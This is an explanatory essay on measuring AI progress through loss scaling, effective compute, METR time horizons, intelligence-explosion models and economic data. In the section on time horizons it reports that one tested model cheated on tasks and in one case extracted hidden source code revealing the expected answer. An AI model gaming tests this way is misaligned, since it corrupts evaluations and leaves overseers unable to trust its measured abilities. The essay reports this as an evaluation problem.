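L = E + AC^(−κ)

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. The rest, AC^(−κ), is the reducible loss, and the exponent κ determines how quickly it shrinks as C grows.

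### What a tenfold rise in compute does

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They used a floor of 1.9 nats, found an exponent of 0.093, and reported a loss of 5.3 nats for a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP. The table applies the formula to larger amounts of compute. Its last column shows inverse perplexity, which is the geometric mean (a kind of average) of the probabilities the model gives to the right token.

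| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible loss | Perplexity | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 5.30 | 3.40 | 200 | 0.50% |
| 10^16 | 4.64 | 2.74 | 104 | 0.96% |
| 10^17 | 4.12 | 2.22 | 61 | 1.63% |
| 10^18 | 3.69 | 1.79 | 40 | 2.50% |
| 10^19 | 3.34 | 1.44 | 28 | 3.53% |

Each tenfold rise in compute in the table cuts reducible loss by 19%. The first tenfold rise also cuts loss by 12% and perplexity by 48%, but these cuts shrink to 9% and 29% by the last row.

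If compute grows tenfold every year, each row represents one year. Loss falls by 0.66, 0.53, 0.43 and 0.34 nats in successive years, so progress measured by loss is slowing. Reducible loss falls by 19% a year, so by that measure progress is steady. The probability of the right token rises by 0.46, 0.67, 0.87 and 1.03 percentage points, so by that measure progress is speeding up.

The speed-up doesn't last. Let R be the reducible loss, which shrinks at a constant relative rate a, so that R′ = −aR. The probability is p = e^(−E−R), and differentiating twice gives

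p″ = a²Rp(R − 1)

This is positive while R is above 1 nat and negative once R falls below that. In the example, progress by this measure stops speeding up at about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Nothing special happens to the models at that point, and the loss curve is smooth there.

Information theorists have good reason to prefer the logarithm, because it makes the information in independent events add up. The nat is therefore a natural unit of prediction error, but this additivity gives no reason to think that equal numbers of nats are equal amounts of intelligence.

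The percentages also depend on the floor, which is an estimate. If it were 1.5 nats instead of 1.9, the same fall from 5.30 to 4.64 would cut the reducible loss by 17%, not 19%. Estimates of the exponent vary more. Gundlach and colleagues note that a 2022 study by Hoffmann and others found 0.154, with different data and a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses 0.063. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute with an exponent of 0.154, 1,700 times with 0.093, and 60,000 times with 0.063. A 60,000-fold increase is almost 16 doublings, which would take about 16 years at one doubling a year and eight years at two.

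Loss also depends on the text and the tokenizer. Computer code is easier to predict than poetry, and a tokenizer that makes longer tokens usually raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text as a whole equally well. So two companies can't determine whose model is better by comparing their training losses.

### From loss to tasks

Training loss measures how well a language model predicts the next token, but people mostly want models to do other things. A measure can correlate with intelligence without being proportional to it. For example, someone who reacts twice as fast isn't twice as intelligent, even though reaction time is measured in milliseconds and has a true zero, and people with faster reactions do slightly better on intelligence tests on average.

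Among models built with the same recipe, loss and benchmark results seem to move together in a regular way. Ho and colleagues, whose work led to the Epoch Capabilities Index, plotted their capability score against training compute for three families of Meta's Llama models. They expected the score to rise linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family, and estimated an average slope of about 0.39 units per tenfold increase. At the overall pace of 0.55 units a year, that is roughly eight months of progress. Since a tenfold increase in compute also cuts reducible loss by a fixed percentage, the two patterns together suggest that each equal percentage cut in reducible loss adds the same number of points to the index. But the logistic curve used to build the index determines which intervals count as equal, so a different curve would give a different relationship between loss and score.

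The relationship is less reliable between recipes. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of them. They compared the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because models trained on different texts can't be compared by loss. At 10^19 FLOP, the largest scale they tried, the NeoX design scored worse than the older GPT-2 design, although it was better at predicting text that neither model had seen. Patel and Han think this may be noise in the benchmark scores, so it's weak evidence by itself, but it fits an earlier finding by Du and colleagues that models could improve their loss for a long time without doing better than guessing on some benchmarks.

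Recent training methods further weaken the connection between training loss and capability. Patel and Han point out that many of the gains of the last two years have come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward success. A model can get much better at programming this way without getting better at predicting ordinary web pages, so its original training loss won't reflect the improvement.

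### Compute adjusted for better methods

Training compute is a count of operations, so it's on a ratio scale. It has grown about fivefold a year for the models that use the most, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, the largest training runs of 2030 would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as those of 2025.

Raw compute leaves out better methods. Anson Ho, the lead author of the paper behind the index, explains the usual correction in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If a new method reaches a given level of capability with a third of the compute, its efficiency gain is 3, and

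effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP by the new method then has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, measured in units of the old method.

Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would need to perform as well as the new one. It resembles mental age in early IQ tests, because both only require judging whether two performances are equal, and rescaling ability can't change that judgment. This makes effective compute more robust than the index, and it seems to give a growth rate without measuring gaps in ability. But a 50% increase in effective compute isn't necessarily a 50% increase in intelligence, just as a ten-year-old who performs like a fifteen-year-old isn't necessarily 50% more intelligent than the average ten-year-old.

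*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies three yearly factors to get the growth rate: 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment in hardware, and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to 10. The factor for algorithms is by far the least certain.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. This needs many models at nearly the same level, and few exist. Ho gives an example of the absurd estimate that can result from using only two. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and did about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a gain in compute efficiency of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

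The alternative is to fit a statistical model to capability, compute and release date together. Ho and colleagues used the Llama families to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. That remainder was 0.297 units a year. With a slope of 0.168 against log compute, getting the same yearly gain from scale alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)). The estimate was 4× a year using only the Llama 2 models and 20× using only the Llama 3.1 models. The less compute appears to help, the higher the estimate of algorithmic progress.

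This calculation depends on the capability scale, unlike the method of drawing lines at a fixed level. It assumes that capability increases linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a nonlinear rescaling of capability would make that relationship nonlinear.

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is at the high end and tracks the models that used the least compute to match a level others had already reached. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on an estimate from the prices of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. That estimate concerns the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

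| Source | What stays fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | score on ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 2.1× | |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | loss | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Tadepalli's main source | score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
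| Ho and colleagues | capability score | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | benchmark score, catching up | | 16× to 60× |

The ranges use different confidence levels, but this doesn't account for all of the spread in the estimates. Ho's own best guess, which includes improvements made after initial training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

Several estimates cluster around 3×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them, including a guess of about 4× by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and remarks on how closely they agree. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one of the three is about the compute needed for training and another is about the cost of running a finished model, and these needn't fall at the same rate.

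The statistical estimates also tend to assume that all companies have equally good methods at any given date. Ho concedes that this is false, and that a critique by Parker Whitfill suggests Ho's earlier figures might be up to nine times too fast.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, improves efficiency only at levels of capability that a larger model has already reached. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it imitated with 3% of the training compute, a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. Distillation wouldn't give the largest training run thirty times the effective compute, because there would be no better model to imitate.

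### Why "efficiency doubled" need not be one number

Effective compute has a single value only if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing transformers with LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats. The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute, so its advantage grows with scale.

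They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical compute budget for a notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else they examined contributes 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360×, compared with the 22,000× that *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies for the same period. With only 10^16 FLOP, the combined gain might be 20×. Someone with a small compute budget who adopted every invention as it appeared would have seen algorithms improve more slowly than hardware.

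The reference method matters as much as the scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains one model after another with the same modern design, a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token. The company invents nothing new but uses 4.1 times as much compute every year. Its models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary transformers. The company's effective compute therefore grows about 6.7-fold a year when measured against LSTMs and 4.1-fold when measured against transformers.

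Effective compute can show that growth is exponential, but its growth rate depends on which training method is used as the reference. Suppose that reducible loss falls as C^(−0.06) with an old method and as C^(−0.09) with a new one, where C is compute. A model trained with the old method then needs C^1.5 to match a model trained with the new method on C. When the new model's compute grows tenfold, its effective compute grows tenfold by the new reference and 10^1.5-fold, or about 32-fold, by the old one. Converting between the references means raising every value to a power, and perhaps changing the unit, which a log-interval scale allows. This conversion is slightly idealized, because the gain from rebalancing model size and text doesn't follow a simple power.

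The evidence for this is still limited. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and that the study extrapolates its results by about five orders of magnitude. Ho also thinks that better data explains much of the measured progress, since capabilities kept improving over a year in which training compute barely grew. Patel and Han's results support this, at least for small models, with a gain of 12.0× from better text between 2019 and 2025 and 3.7× from better designs.

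Effective compute is supposed to be a product of separate gains, so Patel and Han's gains of 12.0× and 3.7× should combine to about 44×. But when they compared the 2019 design and text directly with those of 2025, the combined gain was 1.57× a year, or only about 15× over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar gap. The gains they measured separately multiply to 21.7×, but the combined gain was 7.9×.

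The choice of test changes the multiplier too. The Pile, one of Patel and Han's text collections, includes patents, court opinions, scientific papers and computer code. It did much worse than the simpler collection from 2019, probably because the questions in OLMES are about ordinary English prose. A programming test might well have reversed the result.

### Intelligence as the logarithm of compute

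Effective compute measures what goes into a model, or what would have had to go in without better algorithms. A popular view is that intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues' straight lines fit this view, as do Felten's chess figures, which give about 75 rating points for each doubling of computing power. Benchmark scores also tend to form tidy S-curves when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but lopsided ones when plotted against compute itself. Thorstad's observation that a 33-million-fold increase in transistors didn't make computers 33 million times as intelligent also fits this view.

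If the view is right, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in intelligence, and an explosion looks much harder to achieve.

The logarithmic relationship may come from how capability is measured. Elo ratings are logarithms of playing strength, and the same chess programs show strength growing roughly as compute to the power 0.62. Similarly, if the capability index rises with the logarithm of compute, its exponential rises as a power of compute, and the benchmark scores give no reason to prefer either scale. The S-curves are also weak evidence, because their shape depends on the questions that benchmark designers choose.

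Some of the view survives these objections. If a 2023 model needed ten times the compute of a weaker one built by the same method, that ratio measures compute, so rescaling intelligence can't change it. The further claim that each tenfold increase adds an equal amount of intelligence requires a scale on which those amounts are equal. Using the logarithm of compute also doesn't rule out an explosion, because if compute grew hyperbolically, its logarithm would go to infinity on the same date.

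### A labour explosion

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion avoid the problem by not measuring intelligence at all. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, their central quantity A is the computational efficiency of AI systems that can already do research as well as people. The amount of AI labour is then

L = CA

where C is now the compute available to run the systems. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. More researchers find further improvements in efficiency, and under some conditions the growth feeds on itself.

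The number of copies is a count, so its growth rate is as well defined as that of a population. But Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers become more numerous but no smarter. He regards such models as something like a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that was more effective.

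More labour can't always replace more ability. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In a model that counts only total research labour, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible. Tadepalli's own model therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. A self-sustaining explosion requires both to grow fast enough. The model also includes an overall level of technology, which Tadepalli says "has no natural units", but that level cancels out of the ratios of growth rates used in the conditions for an explosion.

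Tadepalli combines four estimates of annual efficiency growth, ranging from 1.09× to 3.2×. In simulations that vary all the inputs, the conditions for an intelligence explosion never hold in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, but hold in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than learning all the other inputs together.

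Even this model doesn't represent greater intelligence separately, because its capability measure counts tasks that people can already do. It would treat an AI system that chose research directions better than any human only as a more efficient worker on that task, as if better choices were equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is much closer to what Good had in mind.

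## The length of tasks AI systems can complete

Unlike effective compute, METR's time horizon measures what AI systems can do, using a familiar unit, the time people take to do the same work. The best-known evidence that AI is improving exponentially comes from this measure.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks that require skills used in research or software engineering. The tasks take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours.

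METR first times people. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, which is one doubling away from each.) An AI agent then attempts every task, usually six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's results. If a task takes people time t, the agent's estimated chance of success is

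1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The numbers h and k come from the fit. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number k determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve used for chess ratings, with the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating.

METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes an 80% horizon of 25 minutes from METR's report. A curve through those two points has a k of about 0.8.

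| Time the task takes people | Chance that GPT-5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 84% |
| 34 minutes | 75% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 64% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 25% |

The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at less than half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks and be very sensitive to faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of a bug, no system could reach a 99% success rate.

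Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an AI system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures task length by the time people need, not the time an agent spends working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

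### The doubling time and its revisions

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it enlarged the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models (METR, 2026). The table shows doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with old estimates for the oldest models |
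| since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth looks faster in the later periods, though whether the trend really sped up in 2024 is disputed. The columns differ because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line through them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and so measure a slightly different quantity. This changes the growth rate substantially, from 4.6-fold a year (a doubling time of 165 days) to 6.9-fold (131 days).

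In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. The correction lowered its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 293. The estimate had been 289 minutes before the task set was enlarged. The estimate for Opus 4.6, the next model, fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a corrected doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158.

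### When models outgrow the tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. She calls the task set nearly saturated and doesn't take the central figure of 12 hours literally. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which is about 15 months of progress at the recent pace.

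Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into a second problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

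| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a fair description of the year. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker where the work required judgement. When METR asked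 models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. That result is hard to plot on the same curve as the coding tasks, because a program can't mark the designs.

### Whose minutes

Time is measured on a ratio scale, so "the time horizon doubles every few months" has a definite meaning, unlike a doubling of the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a time horizon is measured in minutes of human work on a set of tasks, so it depends on whose work is timed and which tasks are chosen.

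On maintenance tasks from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hires to time tasks. If METR timed only workers who were ten times as fast on everything, every horizon would shrink to a tenth and the doubling time would stay the same. But if the advantage depends on the length of the task, the measured growth rate could be wrong. Suppose METR gave its longest tasks to people twice as fast as those who did its shortest. A task recorded as 16 hours would have taken the slower group 32. Growth from one minute to 16 hours is about ten doublings, but using the slower group's times throughout would make it about eleven, and a measured doubling time of 129 days would become about 117.

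*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much uncertainty about the human times affects METR's results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias, the example above of stronger workers doing harder tasks, because METR has not released the data for it.

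Changing the tasks has a bigger effect. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure hardly works. For example, the time people needed for video-understanding tasks was a poor predictor of which ones AI systems could do. Unlike most paid work, METR's software tasks also come with full instructions and clear criteria for success. People doing that paid work also know their projects far better than a newly hired contractor would.

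*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one from June to October 2026. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolations' conversion of capabilities index scores into hours, which goes well beyond the range METR considers reliable. Still, slower growth on messy work is a bigger problem for a well-defined growth rate than a shorter horizon is, because it means the choice of tasks affects the doubling time as well as the level.

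### Whether capability doubles too

Even if all of this is settled and the horizon on some fixed set of tasks doubles every 129 days, capability doesn't necessarily double too. Gregory Lewis argued in *General capability* (August 2026) that no existing measure of AI, including the horizon, has a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of capability.

The percentage of METR's tasks a model completes rises by about 6 points each time its horizon doubles. The same progress can therefore appear as a horizon growing nearly sevenfold a year or as a score rising by about 17 points a year. Lewis calls "exponentiate the raw score" a good shortcut to METR's results.

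Part of this comes from the choice of tasks. At 6 points per doubling, the score takes about 17 doublings to go from 0% to 100%. Starting from one second, 17 doublings reach about 36 hours, which is roughly the range of the task set. METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly over those doublings, so each doubling of the horizon brings a similar number of new tasks within reach. If the tasks were spaced evenly by the hour instead, later doublings would raise the score much more than earlier ones.

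A third measure is the odds of success. On METR's curve these are (h/t)^k, where h is the model's horizon and t is the task's length, so doubling the horizon multiplies the odds by 2^k on a task of any length. If k is 0.8, that factor is 1.74, and the odds double every 161 days while the horizon doubles every 129. This works only if k is the same for every model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that assuming a shared k predicts held-out results better than fitting one for each model.

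In one example, Lewis takes the horizon literally as an amount of capability. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The difference of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so this one version update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

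That pair of models is shaky evidence. At the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, the gain would be only about 25 minutes, and Lewis notes that on the 80% horizon it is 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole earlier history. Nobody finds this absurd for computing power, though it seems absurd here because people who used both models don't think the second improved on the first by that much. Such impressions are weak evidence about a scale, but they do show that few people believe capability is proportional to the horizon once they see what that implies.

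Lewis also offers an explanation of why horizons grow exponentially. As tasks get harder, the time people need for them may grow exponentially:

time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

A less able person then takes a constant multiple of the time a more able one takes. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions fit this pattern, and so does the spread in METR's timings. If this pattern is right, a model whose ability rises steadily will have an exponentially growing horizon because of how people work, regardless of anything special about AI. The formula doesn't prove that ability really rises steadily, because it defines equal steps of difficulty as those that multiply the time by the same factor. Lewis accepts that the numbers work either way.

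The logarithm of the horizon isn't an even scale either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. So raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability in log-odds, and once they had fixed the scale's zero and unit, these estimates matched METR's log horizons almost exactly. METR's published horizons may therefore track log-odds of success better than they track the length of tasks.

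The best reply to Lewis is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can take on twice as much work at once might well be worth twice as much, whatever we say about its intelligence. Lewis considers this a reasonable proposal. But employers pay for the number of hours someone works, while the horizon measures the longest job a system can probably finish. A builder who can manage a two-year project doesn't earn twice the wage of one who can manage a one-year project. A system with a one-hour horizon may also do a great deal of valuable work if someone can divide a large job into one-hour pieces. The horizon gives some indication of which jobs a system can do without dividing them, and how much a longer horizon is worth depends on how often that matters.

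### Infinite horizons

Ord points out that an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, not unlimited intelligence. If an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, its horizon is finite.

| Chance of a fatal mistake per minute of work | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| 0.1% | 11.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 116 hours |
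| 0 | infinite |

If the chance of a mistake falls tenfold every year, the horizon grows tenfold every year. To reach the last row, the agent only has to go from making very rare mistakes to making none, which doesn't make it any better at choosing what to work on. Real agents don't fit this model exactly. The model implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth as long. In any case, the horizon becomes infinite because the agent never makes a mistake, as with Ord's machine that never breaks down.

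Some forecasters expect the horizon to go to infinity by a definite date. Suppose the next doubling takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 1,290 days in total, so the horizon passes every finite length in about three and a half years. This is hyperbolic growth, with an exponent φ of about 1.15 in the equation X′ = gX^φ.

The evidence so far on whether growth is faster than exponential is mixed. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one. The AI 2027 scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, included a faster-than-exponential curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of that year. A commenter on tdo's thread noted that GPT-5, at 25 minutes, was far below that curve. But in January 2026 Cotra forecast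 a 50% horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, and by early March thought the forecast was much too conservative.

Measurements of single models are too imprecise to quickly distinguish shrinking doubling times from steady exponential growth. In the example with shrinking doubling times, the horizon doubles five times in the first 528 days, compared with 4.1 times under steady growth. That difference is less than one doubling, while the interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 3.6 doublings.

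Forecasts like this one assume that doublings get easier, which could happen for two reasons. AI systems could speed up AI research, so that ability itself rises faster. Or tasks could stop getting harder as they get longer. Someone who can run a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project, and if extra length eventually adds no difficulty, a system of finite ability will have an infinite horizon. The horizon could then go to infinity while ability, measured in log-odds, kept rising at the same steady pace. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the relationship between time and difficulty that holds up to 30 hours, and the relationship could get steeper as easily as flatter.

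The forecasts also assume a set of tasks that nobody has built. METR's tasks are self-contained, and one person can do each alone, while most projects that take months involve other people. Timing several professionals on a year-long task would take at least a year, and the horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year at its recent pace.

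## Economic output as a measure of capability

Employers already pay for the long, messy projects that METR can't yet time. Money has a true zero, as a population count does. Inflation changes the size of the unit from year to year, but statisticians can roughly correct for it. Money also covers every kind of work that people buy, so it looks like the best ratio scale available for AI as a whole.

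Money measures value at current prices. If a rival releases a better model tomorrow, today's best model will probably sell for less, although its abilities won't have changed.

### Revenue

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third. Growth of 144% implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion ($11.6 billion divided by 2.44). Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, gives $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, which leaves $4.7 billion for the first quarter, close to the estimate from Nolan's figures.

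| Period | Revenue per quarter | Gain per quarter | Growth per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 to Q1 2026 (average of two steps) | $1.4bn to $4.7bn | $1.7bn | 83% |
| Q1 to Q2 2026 | $4.7bn to $11.6bn | $6.9bn | 144% |
| Q2 to Q3 2026 | $11.6bn to $17bn | $5.4bn | 47% |

The gain in dollars more than tripled from the first row to the last, while percentage growth nearly halved. Both fell between the last two rows.

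Revenue depends not only on how capable the models are but also on how many customers have heard of the product, how many switch from a rival, and what the company charges, so neither column shows whether Anthropic's models improved faster in spring than in summer. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise the third quarter's growth from 47% to about 52%.

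Falling prices can make revenue shrink while AI does more work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If competition passes that whole saving on to customers, and they then buy twice as much of the same work, revenue falls by a third.

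Revenue also has a ceiling that has little to do with the models' ability. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. Three more years at that pace would bring it to roughly $120 trillion a year, about the output of the whole world economy. Revenue growth has to slow long before then, however good the models get.

### What data centres add to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts everything a country produces, so it avoids the problem of customers moving between companies. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated how much building and equipping data centres had raised US GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the extra investment. Investment above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the difference was spent on imported equipment,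 which adds nothing to US production. Including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom raises the estimated gain to about 0.6%.

These figures describe the demand for AI's inputs. The building work would have raised GDP by about the same amount in the short run even if every chip had then sat idle. In Furman's projection, if spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, its effect on GDP also levels off, at about 0.45%. Yet companies would still add new chips every year, and the models running on them could keep improving.

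Furman's estimate excludes any effect of AI on productivity, and he calls the signs of such an effect "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find only a small effect on economy-wide productivity so far, and think the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. They report that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

When firms are slow to adopt AI, improvements in it can fail to show up in economic output, and later adoption can then look like improvement. Suppose a model halves the time needed for tasks that make up 1% of all work, which saves 0.5% of total working time. If firms then use the same model for 10% of all work, the saving grows tenfold without any change in the model.

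### Trials with software developers

METR has tried to measure productivity more directly, by timing people who work with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

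METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Ten of them, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

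METR considers the new results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, so the trial was missing many of the tasks where AI helps most. The pay had also dropped from $150 an hour to $50. As AI becomes more useful, it gets harder to find people willing to work without it.

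Even with perfect data, it would be hard to put a growth rate on the benefit of AI. For the returning developers, the benefit went from negative to positive, so it has no meaningful percentage growth. A percentage can be calculated for their speed relative to unaided work, which rose about 45%, from 0.84 to 1.22, although the first figure covers all 16 developers and the second only ten of them.

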